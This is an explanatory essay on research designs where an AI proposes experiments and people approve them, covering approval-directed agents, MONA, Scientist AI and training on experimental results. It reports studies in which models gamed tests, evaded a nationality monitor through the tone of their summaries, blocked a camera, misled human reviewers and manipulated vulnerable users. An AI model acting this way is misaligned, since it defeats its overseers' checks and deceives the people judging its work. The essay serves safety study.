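# Designs in which AI proposes research and humans approve it

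## What it means for AI to propose research and people to approve it

In some recent designs for automated research, an AI system proposes what to investigate, and work starts only on the proposals that people approve, much as a grant agency chooses among applications. This appeals to scientists who want more ideas than they can think of themselves. It also appeals to researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing harm, who want a human to decide before an AI's idea is carried out. Both groups assume that the people deciding can tell good proposals from bad ones, and if they can't, the value of their approval is unclear.

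Here, the proposer is the AI system that suggests research questions, hypotheses or experiments. The approver is the person or panel whose consent the work requires. The executor carries out the work once approved, and can be technicians, an automated laboratory, or AI agents (programs that take long series of actions by themselves). One party can hold two roles. For example, an AI company might well use the same model to propose an experiment and to run it.

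Suppose a laboratory works on solid-state batteries, which use a solid electrolyte instead of a liquid one to carry lithium ions between the electrodes. Its AI proposer delivers 30 written proposals. The laboratory has money and staff for five, so a panel of its chemists has to choose.

The chemists may be choosing among hypotheses, experiments or research agendas, depending on what the 30 documents contain. A hypothesis is a claim that could turn out false, such as that a thin coating on the electrolyte lowers the resistance where the electrolyte meets the electrode. An experiment is a procedure that tests such a claim, for example by making ten coated and ten uncoated samples and measuring both. A research agenda is a plan of which questions to pursue and in what order. It might begin with understanding the interface, turn to new materials later, and leave recycling for another decade.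 Approving an experiment commits a few weeks of bench time, while approving an agenda settles many smaller choices that nobody will bring back to the panel. A laboratory can also end up with an agenda that it never approved. If the chemists pick five attractive experiments every quarter from whatever the proposer sends, then after two years they will have followed a research programme set largely by the proposer.

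### What approval is for

The most obvious purpose of approval is to pick good work. Reviewers have to predict how valuable an experiment will be before anyone has done it. A panel that picked five of the 30 proposals at random would have a one-in-six chance of including the best one, and the reviewers' skill is how much they improve on that chance.

AI makes the approver's job harder by making proposals easy to produce. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts crystal structures, proposed 2.2 million of them, and independent experimenters had made 736 by the time of publication. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so these figures don't give a success rate. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a later review by Cheetham and Seshadri, which found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures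 failed on novelty, practical usefulness or feasibility of synthesis. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts the validation of AI-generated ideas at the top of its list of questions for science funders.

Bisht and colleagues think human reviewers know things that the AI proposer does not. Chemists know which published recipes fail in practice and which materials several groups have tried and dropped. Little of this is published, so a model that learns from the literature misses it. But the advantage may not last, because it comes partly from having seen failures, and a laboratory can train a model on its failures. In a 2016 experiment that the same paper describes, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and it beat experienced chemists at predicting the conditions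 for making a family of new compounds.

Stopping harmful work is a different job from judging scientific merit. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine an AI that has to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. People might approve a plan to rent computers and search efficiently through possible remedies. They might reject a plan to spread robotic laboratories that run excellent experiments but badly damage the biosphere, even though it could be the better plan on scientific merit alone. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to spot side effects and potential misuse. This is relatively easy in the example because the damage is visible in the plan. In a real protocol, the danger may lie in one step that only a specialist would recognise, or the text may not mention it at all.

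If one of the laboratory's 30 proposals is harmful, drawing by lot would leave it out five times in six, because the budget covers only five. A panel's record of never approving a harmful proposal is therefore weak evidence that it is vigilant. The budget also stops offering this protection when money is no longer scarce, or when the harmful proposal is the most attractive one on the list. A panel could reject everything, but Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, dismisses the equivalent option for AI as a whole because doing nothing, though quite safe, helps nobody.

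The reviewer's job also includes keeping the purposes of research human. This requires knowing what the field and the public need, and having the standing to decide between conflicting needs. Forecasting skill helps little with this. MatterGen, a system that generates candidate materials, optimises for whatever property its users specify. As Bisht and colleagues point out, before running it, its users have already decided whether a battery material should above all conduct well, stay stable against the electrode or suit mass production.

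They worry that the tools still distort this choice. They call the mechanism the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant. Machine learning needs numbers to optimise and plenty of data, so researchers who use it drift towards problems that supply both. The paper's main evidence is an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times the citations. However, AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied collectively. The reduction is small, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but the direction is consistent with the worry.

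A reviewer who guards the purposes of research also has to notice what is missing from the list, and even a long list can contain few distinct ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four developers about 100 papers in materials science and biology, asked for new hypotheses extending each paper, and estimated how many distinct ideas a batch contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. For biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Some of the overlap surely comes from the task, since every model was extending the same paper. Even so, the battery laboratory would be unwise to assume that its 30 proposals contain 30 distinct ideas, or that a second proposer from another company would add many more.

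### From oracles to hypothesis generators

Work on the safety of this idea predates the systems that now use it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, to see whether people could use a machine far more intelligent than themselves without giving it power to act. They concluded that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. An oracle that answers the question "what should we study next?" is proposing research, and the people who hear the answer are its approvers, whether or not they think of themselves that way.

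Approval-directed agents, proposed in 2014, take the action their overseer would rate highest instead of the action that best achieves a goal. In 2020, Hubinger compared 11 such schemes, including one that trains a model on human approval and one, called STEM AI, that confines a model to science and engineering problems. Hubinger judged each scheme on both safety and competitiveness, because a safe design doesn't protect people if it is too uncompetitive to be used. The same test applies to an approval step that slows a laboratory down. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would not be trained to pursue goals. They meant it to assist human researchers and to serve as a guardrail on more agent-like AI.

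The working systems came from people with a different aim, to speed up science. On 19 May 2026, the journal Nature published papers on two of them, Google DeepMind's hypothesis generator Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia (2026), both systems help generate hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data, and both teams emphasised that a scientist would always be in the loop. That could describe a chemist who spends a week reading 30 proposals or one who quickly approves five in a morning.

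### Who should set the agenda

Nature accompanied the two papers with an editorial titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*. Two months earlier, in the same journal, Wang (2026) had argued in *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'* that designers should aim for platforms that leave room for creativity, responsibility and surprise, rather than make complete automation the central goal. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, a 2026 opinion article, shifts the focus from whether people are present to whether they can stay meaningfully engaged with systems they find opaque.

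Bisht and colleagues make the most detailed case for AI as a collaborator, and it differs from Wang's. They hold that choosing a problem differs in kind from solving one, because the choice means weighing theoretical importance, feasibility, cost and what a community needs, and nobody has managed to reduce that to a formula. They say the celebrated successes support this view. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that people had stated fifty years earlier and that already had a clear test of success. They also cite a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell under full automation.

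All this concerns current systems, though. The same paper calls autonomous AI scientists a goal worth pursuing, partly because expert judgement is scarce and partly because human scientists avoid long, risky projects. It proposes that developers train models on public reviews of research proposals, so that future systems can pick worthwhile questions without instruction. On this view, people should choose the problems until machines can do it well. Someone who thinks only people have the right to decide the purposes of research would want them to keep choosing even then, and no benchmark result would settle that disagreement.

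OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision. For now, people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A researcher differs from an intern mainly in coming up with the questions, and this description of 2026 does not commit OpenAI to having people choose the questions in 2028.

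The two positions differ partly because they concern different subjects. Bisht and colleagues restrict their argument to the natural sciences, where a synthesis can take months and the result still needs interpreting. They do not dispute autonomy in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. Research on AI falls between the two. A training run produces a score far sooner than a furnace produces a usable crystal, so the argument from slow feedback is much weaker. The McNamara problem remains, because someone still has to decide whether the score measures anything worth having.

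Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most direct figures on how far the shift has gone. Its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself* sorts employees' work into executing a task that someone else has specified, designing an approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems deserve work. Claude did well on precisely specified experiments, but large gaps remained in its judgement when choosing goals. Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

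The 26% needs careful reading because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and "led" leaves open who picked the question. Outside evidence supports the general picture of fast change. The evaluation organisation METR studied the company from within, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and a measure of speed cannot show who sets the direction of the research.

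Bisht and colleagues consider the most important objection here, which is that if human oversight becomes nominal as systems improve, "collaborator" is just a polite label for a machine working alone. They answer that people will withdraw only from the parts of the work where developers have fixed the problems. This seems too hopeful. People may also withdraw because proposals arrive faster than they can read them, or because many earlier ones were fine. The result is rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without a review that could have changed the decision. This can happen even if the machine has not become good at choosing problems.

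### The choices a designer faces

The design choices roughly follow the order of the work. In training, the designer can reward the proposer for proposals that people approve or for proposals that turn out well, and these rewards differ whenever the reviewers are wrong. The designer also chooses the form of the output, which might be a probability attached to a statement, a single plan, or a portfolio, meaning a ranked list from which people choose some proposals to pursue. A portfolio also needs a ranking method. In the battery laboratory, ranking the best idea 25th would largely decide against it before the chemists saw the list.

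The designer next has to find out how closely the panel's estimates match the proposals' real worth, and how much a choice among 30 options restrains a proposer that wrote all 30. Critiques or assistance from other AI systems might let the chemists judge work beyond their own expertise, but can also steer them. Someone then has to carry out the five approved projects, and the designer must decide whether the proposer may take any part, since an executor that can alter the plan can do work the panel didn't approve. The last step, which is easy to skip, is to audit the panel. A panel that funds five proposals a quarter looks the same from outside whether or not it reads them, so the designer needs a test, such as slipping in a proposal with a known flaw and seeing whether the chemists fund it.

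## Training the proposer on approval instead of results

The case for training a proposer on approval, even though results are the laboratory's goal, comes from AI safety. It starts with a 2014 essay in which AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. The essay is still online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*.

### Christiano's rule

Christiano describes an AI with a human overseer. Before each action, the AI predicts how the overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, for example for a few hours. Then it takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The overseer doesn't have to rate every action, because the AI works from predictions. For a proposer, the possible actions are the proposals it could submit.

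A goal-directed agent follows the same loop with a different quantity in it. Its designer writes down a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent takes the action whose outcome it expects to score best. In symbols, the rules are:

- Goal-directed: choose the action *a* with the highest E[U(outcome of *a*)]
- Approval-directed: choose the action *a* with the highest E[overseer's considered rating of *a*]

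E[…] stands for the expected value, the average over everything the AI thinks might be the case, weighted by probability.

Suppose the battery laboratory wants lower electrical resistance in its test cells, and its proposer is weighing three ideas. The numbers are invented.

| Proposal | Predicted fall in measured resistance | Predicted rating from the chemists (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Coat the electrode | 10% | 7 |
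| Try a new glass electrolyte, for reasons the chemists can't follow | 30% | 4 |
| Test the existing cell at 80 °C instead of 25 °C | 80% | 1 |

A goal-directed proposer that aims to minimise measured resistance submits the hot test. Ions move more easily in a warm solid, so the reading falls without any improvement to the battery. An approval-directed proposer submits the coating experiment, since any chemist would spot the flaw in the hot test. But it also passes over the glass, which may be the best idea of the three. Christiano accepts this drawback. An action has to look good to both the AI and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision.

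The ratings also need to reflect how harmful an outcome would be. In Christiano's example, an AI is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI drives. For the same reason, a proposer would suggest an experiment with a 1% chance of starting a laboratory fire. If the overseer would rate a fire −200, the expected rating falls to 0.99 − 2, or about −1, and the proposer chooses something else.

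In a later version, Christiano described how to train such a system with existing methods. The AI carries out most of its chosen actions directly and sends a small share to a human, who scores each one between −1 and 1. Training favours actions that would score well if a human reviewed them. In the designs discussed here, people see every proposal before work starts, but they have just as little time for careful reading, so most of the training scores would probably have to come from a model of the reviewers.

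### What approval is supposed to make easier

The main attraction is that nobody has to state a long-term goal. "Minimise measured resistance" was a bad goal, and "make better batteries" leaves open how to weigh cost against toxicity and charging speed. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching the goal. Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail more mildly. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent acts half-heartedly, and the overseer can notice and correct the next action. Chemists who had overrated one kind of experiment could rate the next one lower.

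Rating an action also takes less knowledge than rating a whole future. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To get a sensible choice from the AI, the overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence, not where it actually is. Christiano concludes that the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows, and nothing more.

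People often say that training on approval requires an overseer slightly more capable than the AI, which can still be a lot to ask. In a later essay on the website Arbital, Christiano requires only that the user be "within striking distance" of the AI, so that a person might take a few days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. Arbital's copy of the 2014 essay lists what could keep the overseer that close: more time per decision, powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Each approval-directed system could also help oversee its more capable successor.

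This is most plausible where humans can make up for lesser ability by taking more time. A chemist with three days can check a calculation that took the AI a second, but won't be able to work out whether an untried synthesis will work if the AI's confidence rests on patterns in data that the AI can't explain.

The later Arbital essay and its comments also record a dispute about what happens when the AI's model of the overseer is wrong. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people would be enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them, so an AI with a roughly correct model would ask before doing anything drastic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected (in Christiano's summary) that the AI might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, use the wrong definition of "utility", and do something irreversible. Christiano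 replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human.

Ryan Carey's comment on the essay seems harder to answer. Carey grants that the argument may hold for actions people normally take, but argues that an optimiser searches for extremes and can find an unusual action that its model of the overseer rates far too highly. A proposer that drafts 10,000 proposals and submits the one with the highest predicted rating is searching in this way.

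### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA aims to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want. It specifically addresses multi-step hacks, where a harmless-looking early step makes a later cheat possible.

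Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and error, adds up the rewards from the current step onwards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a forecast:

r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the current step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes it without seeing what happens next. Training optimizes only the current step, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

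The battery laboratory's proposer might suggest a way to measure resistance and, a month later, a material to test. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the proposer for a lenient measurement when the material passes, whereas MONA would reward it only according to what the chemists think the measurement is worth when they first see it. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. They add that this is no guarantee, since an agent can still find a multi-step cheat by luck.

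They compared the methods in three small environments designed to encourage cheating. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model began to exploit this gap after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model scored lower on the training reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the set-up is somewhat artificial.

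The second environment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this data, nationality predicted the rewarded answer perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average a model can reach without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. They had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones with the same finances, and then to decide by the tone. MONA-trained models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application hardly affected their decisions. Each method had five runs.

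The third environment was a toy grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitors it. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026) revisited DeepMind's published data for a neural-network version of this test in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and completing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer completed it as intended 99.9% of the time and never cheated.

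No laboratory has a perfect overseer, so Heath instead used a model that had learned from examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. In the best run there was still no cheating, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. Farquhar and colleagues had more success with imperfect forecasts. They added random noise to the overseer's estimates and could still get good behaviour, though with a lot of noise the agent had to look more than one step ahead.

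The overseer's approval also has to remain a forecast rather than a measurement of results. In the loan environment, the researchers tried a shortcut in which a second model, which they did not train further, made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval score. Cheating returned because the model in training learned to sway the second model through the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes, from the overseer's own prediction, which is the safest, to playing out the real consequences, which makes MONA identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

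Expert forecasters come in between, but the paper points out a weakness in them. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly forecast a high reward and so endorse the cheat. A panel asked to forecast whether an experiment will lower the measured resistance could make the same mistake with the hot test cell. To avoid this, the panel has to forecast whether the experiment will be worth having done.

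MONA sacrifices some performance almost by definition, because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward and MONA does not. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have struggled to teach that move, since no human overseer would have forecast its value. The glass electrolyte in the table poses the same problem. But if the approval score reflects how well an expert would do from the position the action leads to, in theory the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for AI whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and in early 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the day.

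The MONA paper also says that MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step. A MONA-trained agent still gains by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. This is a serious gap for a research proposer, because submitting a proposal is a single step. The chemists read a document and score it, and training rewards anything in the document that raises the score.

### Persuasion

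Training on approval rewards the proposer for anything that raises the panel's score. That can be sound reasoning, but it can also be confident prose, a flattering reference to the panel's favourite theory, or preliminary data that nobody will check.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train chatbots on people's ratings, usually with a model that imitates the human raters. The researchers trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who reviewed answers had three minutes for each one, and the ten students who reviewed programs had ten minutes for each.

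Across three set-ups, reviewers' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for question answering with one reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but could pass all of a reviewer's three to five tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

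In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these figures and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the percentages above are not a reliable basis for estimating how much approval training would weaken a review panel.

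*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to fool than chemists, but the 2% result still matters for anyone who checks a proposer by sampling. If one reviewer in 50 falls for a certain kind of bad argument, and the proposer can tell which one, a spot check of a few reviewers will probably miss the problem.

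*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out mathematically when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. This happens when agreeable answers are more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 20% of a proposer's drafts build on the panel's favourite theory, but 40% of its top-rated drafts do. Training on the ratings will then produce more such drafts, even if the theory is false. The paper proposes keeping the model as close as possible to the normally trained version without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before training. A laboratory could use this remedy only against faults it can measure.

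An AI can also become more persuasive and less accurate for reasons unrelated to ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factors that made chatbots more persuasive on political questions tended to make them less accurate. Telling the chatbot to use information was the most persuasive instruction, and it substantially lowered accuracy. A panel of scientists may be harder to sway than the public, but good scientists also write proposals dense with facts and figures, so the panel may not treat that density as a warning sign.

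### Letting the present overseer judge the plan

Christiano anticipated part of this problem in his 2014 essay, acknowledging that an overseer may rate some actions highly without understanding them, and that an agent that maximises ratings may find those actions. He suggested applying approval to the AI's internal steps too, so that a search for ways to fool the overseer would itself get a low rating. This requires access to the AI's reasoning. Other responses to the problem use AI critics to help the overseer or, as in the Scientist AI proposal, train a system so that the effects of its answers don't influence what it learns.

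In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends the idea for readers who doubt iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's proposal to raise the abilities of an AI and its overseer together in small steps. Byrnes doesn't believe IDA could produce very powerful AI, but thinks the approval idea may remain viable without it. His argument builds on work by Abram Demski. If an AI maximises the evaluation a human will eventually give, it has a reason to manipulate the human. If the human's present judgement decides between plans, a plan to brainwash the human gets a low score, because the human scoring it has not yet been brainwashed.

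Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by pretending to be honest, but while considering the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it and is put off. People sometimes behave like this even when they are sure that nobody will find out, so Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI could in principle work the same way.

The reply succeeds only if the judge sees the AI's actual plan. Any chemist would reject "exaggerate the pilot data so that the panel says yes", but the panel sees only the proposal containing the exaggerated data. The judging would therefore have to happen inside the AI, through a model of the chemists that has access to the AI's plans. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems with this. First, people can't inspect billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model of them has to do it, and its judgments will sometimes differ from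 theirs. Second, the model is limited to what those people know. If the AI considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, the model can't tell whether that is sensible. Byrnes says the post offers no plan for solving either problem.

A reader commented on the post that if imagined approval drifts from what is actually good, there is no feedback to correct it. In research, that feedback would naturally come from experimental results.

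### Training on experimental results

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a proposer on results. A language model writes an idea, a second model turns it into code, and a computer cluster runs the experiment and returns a score. The researchers gave the system two problems. The first was to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics, scored by the small model's accuracy on test questions. The second was to train a small language model from scratch to predict text as well as possible after 25 minutes of training.

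They then trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning with these scores as the reward. An idea that failed to run scored zero. On the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. The higher average is still below the 0.480 that the original method reached without changes. Much of the improvement probably came from proposing ideas that ran without crashing.

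On the language-model problem, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. The model also spent less time reasoning before it answered. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complex ideas, which failed to run more often. They briefly tried some remedies, such as a penalty for similar ideas, without clear gains. The lay summary of *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* says that models "converge on safe, simple ideas", where "safe" means unlikely to fail.

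This would suit a laboratory that carries out every idea it receives. The battery laboratory picks five proposals from 30, and at the same rate of repetition, about 28 of the 30 would be variations on two modest improvements. Training on approval might not prevent this, because reviewers who mark down risky proposals would teach the proposer to avoid risk, just as scoring failures at zero did.

Results were more useful as information for the proposer than as a training reward. In another experiment, Si and colleagues showed models the scores of earlier ideas without training them further. They asked the models for both variations on successful ideas and completely new ones, with more variations as the search went on. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On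 the language-model problem, the time needed to reach a fixed standard fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had already reduced it to 2.1 minutes. The search used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which were stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from the method.

Experimental scores are also open to cheating. Several times during early development, some of the models' changes let the small language model see the words it was supposed to predict, until the researchers fixed the evaluation to prevent this. Like the hot test cell, these ideas improved only the measurement.

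One compromise is to show people the outcomes of a proposal before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a method by Liang and colleagues in which raters see a simulation of what an action leads to. This should make persuasion harder, since a polished proposal is less impressive when raters can see that it would probably fail. Farquhar and colleagues advise against the method for very capable systems, because a reward that depends on outcomes can bring back multi-step cheating. Which danger is greater probably depends on what the proposer produces. If it produces single experiments that the panel judges one at a time, it has little room for multi-step cheating, and persuasion is the bigger worry. Rewarding outcomes becomes much riskier when the proposer produces a research agenda, because early steps can determine how people measure the later ones.

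In many fields, the time and expense of experiments will limit training on results. Si and colleagues ran 128 or 256 experiments in each round of training. At five experiments a quarter, the battery laboratory would need more than six years for one round of 128, while its chemists could rate 128 proposals in a few weeks. Training on results also means carrying out ideas that nobody has approved. On the mathematics problem alone, Si and colleagues attempted about 10,000 experiments, in 40 rounds of 256 ideas. That may be acceptable on a closed computer cluster with a fixed budget. In a laboratory that works with flammable materials, it would mean suspending the approval step for as long as the training lasted.

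## Asking a predictor questions instead of asking for plans

Approval and experimental results both arrive after a proposer submits its proposal, so training on either can reward the proposer for influencing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a design called Scientist AI that would treat neither as a reward. It would use experimental results only as evidence for estimating how likely statements are to be true, and people would use the estimates to decide what to do. The chemists in the battery laboratory would ask it for the probability that a coating lowers a cell's resistance at 25 °C, rather than for a plan.

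Humans would still have to ask the right question. If they asked whether heating the test cell to 80 °C would lower the measured resistance, a perfect predictor would put the chance near 100%, even though heating the cell would not make the battery any better.

### The research cycle

The 2025 proposal treats research as a cycle. The system starts with data and forms several competing theories, each with a probability. An experiment generator, which is a neural network, then samples experiments that would help to tell the theories apart. The more information an experiment should yield, the more often the generator suggests it. People perform or simulate the experiments, so nothing happens in the laboratory unless somebody agrees to do it. The system then adds the results to its data, updates the probabilities, and repeats the cycle.

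Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty between theories, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For two theories and an experiment that either succeeds or fails, the standard formula is:

information gain = H(p̄) − [P₁ × H(p₁) + P₂ × H(p₂)]

P₁ and P₂ are the current probabilities of the theories, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success they predict. p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂, weighted by P₁ and P₂. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The part in brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if the chemists knew which theory was right.

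Suppose the chemists think two theories of the battery's high resistance are equally likely. In the first, the cause is a chemical layer that forms on the electrode, and in the second, it is tiny gaps between the solids. A coating has a 0.9 chance of lowering the resistance if the first theory is right and a 0.1 chance if the second is. The average is 0.5, so the information gain from testing the coating is H(0.5) − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.4, the gain would be only 1 − 0.97, or about 0.03 bits. The gain also depends on prior opinion, so if the chemists were already 99% sure of the first theory, even the 0.9-versus-0.1 experiment would yield only about 0.02 bits.

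The formula treats all uncertainty alike. If the chemists had two theories about why the electrolyte turns yellow in storage, an experiment that separated them equally well would also score 0.53 bits, even if the colour didn't matter to anyone. Testing a cell design with a 95% chance of working under both resistance theories would score zero, because the result would favour neither theory, though the design might be the battery the laboratory needs. Someone has to choose which theories go into the calculation and how many bits justify a month of bench time or a risk of fire, and those choices largely set the research agenda.

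There are too many possible experiments to calculate the gain for each, so Bengio's team would train a second network to estimate it from simulations. In each simulation, the system picks a candidate experiment and a theory, then draws an outcome using the theory's probabilities. It divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its overall probability and takes log₂ of the result. For the coating experiment, a success under the first theory gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85, and a failure gives log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Successes occur nine times in ten under this theory, so the average is 0.53 bits, as before.

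Unlike training on real results, this training doesn't require anyone to carry out unapproved experiments, because the outcomes are simulated. But the generator depends on the theories behind the simulations. If both explanations of the resistance are wrong, it will still recommend experiments to distinguish between them.

### Keeping facts apart from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions. The Predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true.

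An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write. People often write to persuade or sell, so the model can pick up their aims as well as their errors. The Predictor's developers would therefore treat direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs in its training data as facts, and rewrite almost everything else as a record that a certain source made a claim at a certain time. For example, "This electrolyte survives 1,000 charging cycles" would become "The manufacturer stated in March 2025 that this electrolyte survives 1,000 charging cycles". The second sentence is true even if the manufacturer was wrong, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the original claim is true.

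Suppose the evidence so far gives the electrolyte a 20% chance of surviving that long, and that the manufacturer would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The probability after reading the claim is then (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%. A model that treated the claim as true would be far too confident. The Predictor could also learn that journals mostly publish successes, though it couldn't recover the details of unrecorded failures.

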